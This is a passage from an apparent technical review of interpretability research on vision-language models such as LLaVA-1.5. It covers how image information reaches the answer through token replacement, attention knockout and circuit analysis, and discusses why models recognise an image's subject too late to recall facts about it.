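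The model had to describe the image, say whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?", with its reply already begun as "It is a". The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Visual tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
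| The object's and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The object's patches and those up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Ranked highest by gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Most of the information about a small object therefore lies in its own patches and those next to them. Some image encoders seem to store information about the whole image in a few background tokens with very large norms, but LLaVA-1.5 hardly needs these tokens to name an object.

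The percentages for descriptions probably come from very few images. Although 4,318 images passed the filters, figures such as 33.33% and 71.79% fit a sample of 39. With a sample that small, the true value behind the 72% could be from about 56% to 84%. The results for a related model, LLaVA-Phi, seem to come from several hundred images and follow the same order from highest to lowest: 83% for the object's patches and those next to them, 61% for the gradient ranking and 9% for random tokens.

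Replacing only the object's own patches leaves two thirds of the descriptions correct. CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, mixes information between patches, so neighbouring patches can already contain information about the object when they reach the language model. This may also be why, when Kravets and colleagues edited the patches inside the bounding box, their frozen model with CLIP still named most objects.

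### Blocking the way to the last position

Replacing a visual token hides its content from every other position. Attention knockout is more selective, because it leaves the token in place and only stops chosen positions from attending to it. The researcher sets the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. For example, if a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three earlier positions, the weights are normally 67%, 24% and 9%. Blocking the first position changes them to 0%, 73% and 27%, so a knockout also makes the position draw more heavily on the remaining ones.

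Neo and colleagues used this method on LLaVA-1.5 with their open questions. They blocked about ten layers at a time, and then all layers. A value of 1.00 means the model answered as well as it did before the blocking.

| Patches blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
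| The object's and adjacent ones | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All the others | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position seems to collect information about the object mainly in the middle-to-late layers, roughly where the logit lens finds the most object names at the patches. Blocking all the other patches has the largest effect in the first ten layers, which Neo and colleagues take to mean that the model processes the wider scene early. But this knockout removes more than 500 positions at once, so part of the loss may come from the sudden change in the remaining attention weights.

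When the last position can't attend to the object's tokens or their neighbours at any layer, 33% of the correct answers become wrong, compared with 87% when Neo and colleagues replaced the same tokens. Information that CLIP has spread to more distant patches was available in both experiments, so it can't explain most of the answers that stay correct when attention is blocked. The model therefore needs what these tokens contain, but much of it can reach the last position through other positions. These could be patches later in the image or words between the image and the last position, all of which could still attend to the object.

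### Through the words of the prompt

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the route through the words. They applied knockouts to four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, using questions that the models normally answered correctly. They blocked nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability p of the answer:

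`change = 100 × (p_after − p_before) / p_before`

The detailed results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. When the question's words couldn't attend to the image, the probability fell by about 60% on average in the first few layers. It fell again around layer 10, by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two. Blocking the last position from attending to the question reduced the probability by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the image made hardly any difference, except for a slight drop with one question type.

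In these tests, image content mostly travels to the question's words and from there to the last position. The early drop came mainly from patches outside the objects the question mentions, and the later drop mainly from the objects' own patches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information about the image as a whole reaches the question's words first, followed by the relevant details.

A difference in the questions may explain why this seems to contradict Neo and colleagues' direct route. Three of the six GQA types include the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The model can compare "wood" and "metal" with the image at the positions of those words, so the last position only has to collect the result. "What is on the bed?" lists no possible answers, so the last position is more likely to need information directly from the patches. The one type with a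 slight direct effect, which includes "In which part of the image is the dog?", also lists no answers. However, questions about what two objects have in common don't list answers either, and they showed no clear direct effect.

The two studies also measure the effect of blocking differently. If blocking lowers an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.36, Zhang and colleagues record a 60% drop, but Neo and colleagues would still count the answer as correct if it remained the most likely one.

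*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) used the instruction "describe the image", which is closer to LiMBeR's "A picture of" because it gives no hint of the content. The main model was InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions before and after each knockout. An F1 score then combined the share of original objects that remained with the share of objects in the new description that matched the original. Even knockouts with little real effect scored only about 0.8, because the matching was imprecise.

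When the generated words couldn't attend to the image at any layer, the score was 0.4. All the image content then had to pass through the words of the instruction, yet the model could still name the most prominent things. For a photograph of pigeons with a bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel. The missing details apparently come directly from the image patches. Kaduri and colleagues checked where the model normally attends when it writes about 231 of these lost details. In layers 30 to 40, attention peaked on the object or within one token of it in 73% of cases.

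They repeated the experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Neo and colleagues had used, and found the same pattern. One model can therefore use both routes, getting the gist of the image through the words and the details directly from the patches.

The opposite knockout, in which the instruction's words couldn't attend to the image, reduced the score to zero. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that these words hold an essential description of the image. But in their examples, InternVL2 apologised and said it couldn't see or describe images, so the words may only need to convey that an image is present for the model to describe it. LLaVA-1.5 provides better evidence that the words contribute content, because it kept writing descriptions but most of what it wrote didn't match the images.

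Kaduri and colleagues also tested what kind of image content the instruction's vectors hold. They saved these vectors from InternVL2 and had the model answer new yes-or-no questions from them alone. Guessing would give 50%. The model was right 73.5% of the time about the type of scene and 72.5% about artworks, but only 46.7% about counts and about colours. When they added the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention, the model averaged 81.5% over ten kinds of question, compared with 84.8% with the full image.

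In LiMBeR, only "A" and "picture" come between the image and the last position, "of". The vectors at those two positions could carry some of the image's gist, but GPT-J has never been trained to use them in this way. This would be easy to test by blocking attention to the image patches from "A" and "picture", or from "of" instead, and comparing the captions.

### A summary in the last patches?

Information could also collect in the last visual tokens. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied factual questions such as "Which city is this building located in?" They measured how much each visual token contributes, through attention, to the last word of the phrase that refers to the image, here "this building". In LLaVA's first attention layer, the largest contributions came from about the last 36 of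 the 576 tokens, which they suggest may summarise the image. Attention in the middle layers, mainly 16 and 17, then moves information from the phrase to the last position. This second step matches what Zhang and colleagues found.

To test the idea of a summary, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last row of patches to every other patch. The model answered exactly as well as before, whether they blocked it at any particular depth or in all layers. This is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need to build a summary in the last row to name an object. It doesn't rule out a summary that CLIP had already placed there, because blocking attention inside the language model wouldn't remove it. The last row also contains only 24 tokens, fewer than the group that Basu and colleagues identified.

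A large attention contribution doesn't show that the model needs the information. The last patches are also closest to the question, and the first attention layer may simply give more weight to nearby positions. Replacing those 36 tokens with average ones, on the same factual questions, would show whether the answers depend on them.

### What happens at each depth?

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) divided the layers into stages without blocking anything. They showed the model photographs of dogs, always with the question "Does this image show an animal?", and trained a linear classifier for each layer to predict the breed from the vector at the last position. They then reworded the question and checked which layers' classifiers became less accurate.

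In layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the wording made little difference. In the next layers, even small changes mattered, and replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" mattered less between layers 12 and 15 and then more again. From this they infer four stages:

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5, 32 layers | Qwen2-VL, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
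| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Working out the answer | 12–15 | about 10–20 |
| Preparing the form of the answer | 16 onwards | 21–28 |

The measurements don't fully support the stage labels. A new wording can shift the whole vector at the last position, causing a classifier trained on the old wording to fail even when the breed is just as easy to read. Training a new classifier for each wording would show whether the breed had become harder to read or the vector had only shifted. The boundaries between stages are also rough, because the 40% drop at layer 13 came from a change in wording but falls in the stage for working out the answer.

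The general order does agree with other evidence. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position of LLaVA-1.5-13B. The correct answer appeared in lower case around the middle layers, with a probability of about 20% to 70% depending on the type of question. The capitalised form replaced it in later layers, so the model determines the answer well before its written form.

Attention weights are less reliable than knockouts for identifying the layers where a model uses the image. InternVL2's generated words attend to the image most strongly in roughly the first five layers, but when Kaduri and colleagues allowed access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the descriptions were nearly as good as usual. *FlowMM* (2025) reports little attention between image and text in the shallow layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and proposes that those layers mainly process the two separately. In the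 LLaVA models, blocking attention between image and text in the early layers did the most damage. The models differ, but a model can still depend on information carried by a small attention weight and may not use what a large one carries.

### Can a model recognise something too late to recall facts about it?

The timing may matter most when a question requires knowledge that isn't in the picture. In text-only models, MLPs in early layers add facts about a person or place at the positions of its name, and attention later carries the relevant fact to the last position. If the prompt contains the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers can add "Argentina", but if it contains only a photograph, the model has to identify the glacier first. If that happens in a middle layer, the layers that hold the fact have already run, and a transformer can't go back to them.

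Language models have a similar problem with text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied two-step questions, in which the model must first identify something the question only describes and then recall a fact about it. The lower layers handle the first step and the upper layers handle the second. When the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer.

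In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested whether images cause the same difficulty. They asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia images, using only images whose subject the model could name. They compared each model with the language model it was built from, which received the subject's name as text. Models trained on images and text from the start had no separate language model, so they served as their own comparison. Each pair answered 1,000 questions, and in a second run the models wrote out some reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

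| Model | Name as text | Image | Name as text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with images. Four of those, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost two to four points, which is a small difference for 1,000 questions. The LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points.

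Writing out their reasoning helped most models more when they were given images than when they were given names. This fits the explanation, because once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through the early layers as ordinary text. LLaVA-1.5-7B was an exception, and Venhoff and colleagues say that reasoning often made its answers less well structured.

Fine-tuning on images may have caused the LLaVA models to lose some facts that the original language model retains, which weakens the comparison. Asking LLaVA the same questions with the name given as text would show how much was lost. A frozen model would avoid the problem, since its weights are the same in both conditions.

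Venhoff and colleagues then searched five of the models for the layers involved. They added noise to the name or the image and used gradients to estimate which blocks' outputs accounted for the change in the answer. For names, these blocks were in the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. With images, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL also used both places, but the three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position.

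Another test used linear classifiers to identify which of 50 kinds of thing an image showed. The classifiers used the vectors of the question's words, not the visual tokens, so they measured when the identity reached the words. They did well at every layer of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but in the LLaVA models they did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. Venhoff and colleagues take this as evidence that LLaVA recognises things late, but its visual tokens may contain the identity long before the words do.

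Basu and colleagues found that the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 matter most for factual questions about images. This may not contradict the result for LLaVA, because they disturbed the question instead of the image. They replaced "this building" with a name such as "Taj Mahal", then copied activity from the undisturbed run into one group of layers at a time to see which restored the original answer. Restoring the early layers at those words can remove the effect of the false name, whether or not these layers supply any facts about the building in the photograph. Adding noise to the image is a more direct test of how the model uses it.

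They also edited the output weights of a single early MLP, which raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on questions that LLaVA had got wrong. Editing later layers worked less well. But the procedure searches for an output that produces the desired answer, so its success shows only that an early layer can supply a fact, not that it normally does.

To test the cause more directly, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions per LLaVA model that the original language model answered correctly and LLaVA didn't. They recorded the early MLP outputs at the name in the original model, then inserted these outputs, which LLaVA seemed to lack, at a chosen position in LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

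The 35% probably overstates the effect. Venhoff and colleagues chose the position using a score that favours the original model's answer, which was correct for these questions, and they reported the best of several ranges of layers. The inserted outputs also come from a model that has read the name, so they may already contain the answer. Inserting outputs for a different place in the same country would help show whether LLaVA uses the place's identity or just the fact being asked about.

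### Do images and text use the same components?

Late recognition could be one reason a model answers the same question differently when it gets an image instead of text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on matching image and text versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when activity from a different example replaces that of every other component. On average, the text circuits contained about 7% of the components and the image circuits about 15%.

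They measured overlap as Shukor and Cord did for weights and corrected it for chance as Cohen's κ does, so 0% is the overlap expected between random circuits and 100% is a complete match. Overlap averaged 18%, with close to zero at the positions of the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the question's words, and 38% at the last position. Gemma 3 was trained on images and text together, so the separation isn't only a result of adding images to an already trained language model.

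Different components can still perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the text and image circuits with little loss, both at the question's words and at the last position. At the positions of the image and its text equivalent, swapping did no better than inserting random components. This swap required ignoring where in the image or text each component had acted, which may have lowered the score somewhat.

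These results are compatible with the large overlap that Shukor and Cord found in frozen language models. They counted weights that matter anywhere in the input, whereas a circuit consists of particular heads and neurons at particular positions, so even a frozen model could use different components for the same task with images and with text.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens become more similar to the matching text in later layers, mostly after the other positions have taken information from them. They therefore copied visual tokens from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the rest of the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. They chose the best layers after trying many combinations, which inflates the gain, but the same procedure helped less with text in 79% of cases.

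The results for facts about people and landmarks fit the late-recognition account least well, improving by only 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 2.4 in Pixtral and 1.8 in Gemma 3. In the LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found that copying visual tokens back corrected 13% of the failed answers, slightly fewer than inserting MLP outputs at random positions. If the visual tokens simply became recognisable too late, a second pass through the early layers should have helped more.

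The visual tokens may never contain the name of the image's subject in a form the early MLPs can use. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need better processing at the question's words to identify that subject. Copying the later vectors of those words back to the early layers, while leaving the visual tokens unchanged, would test this.
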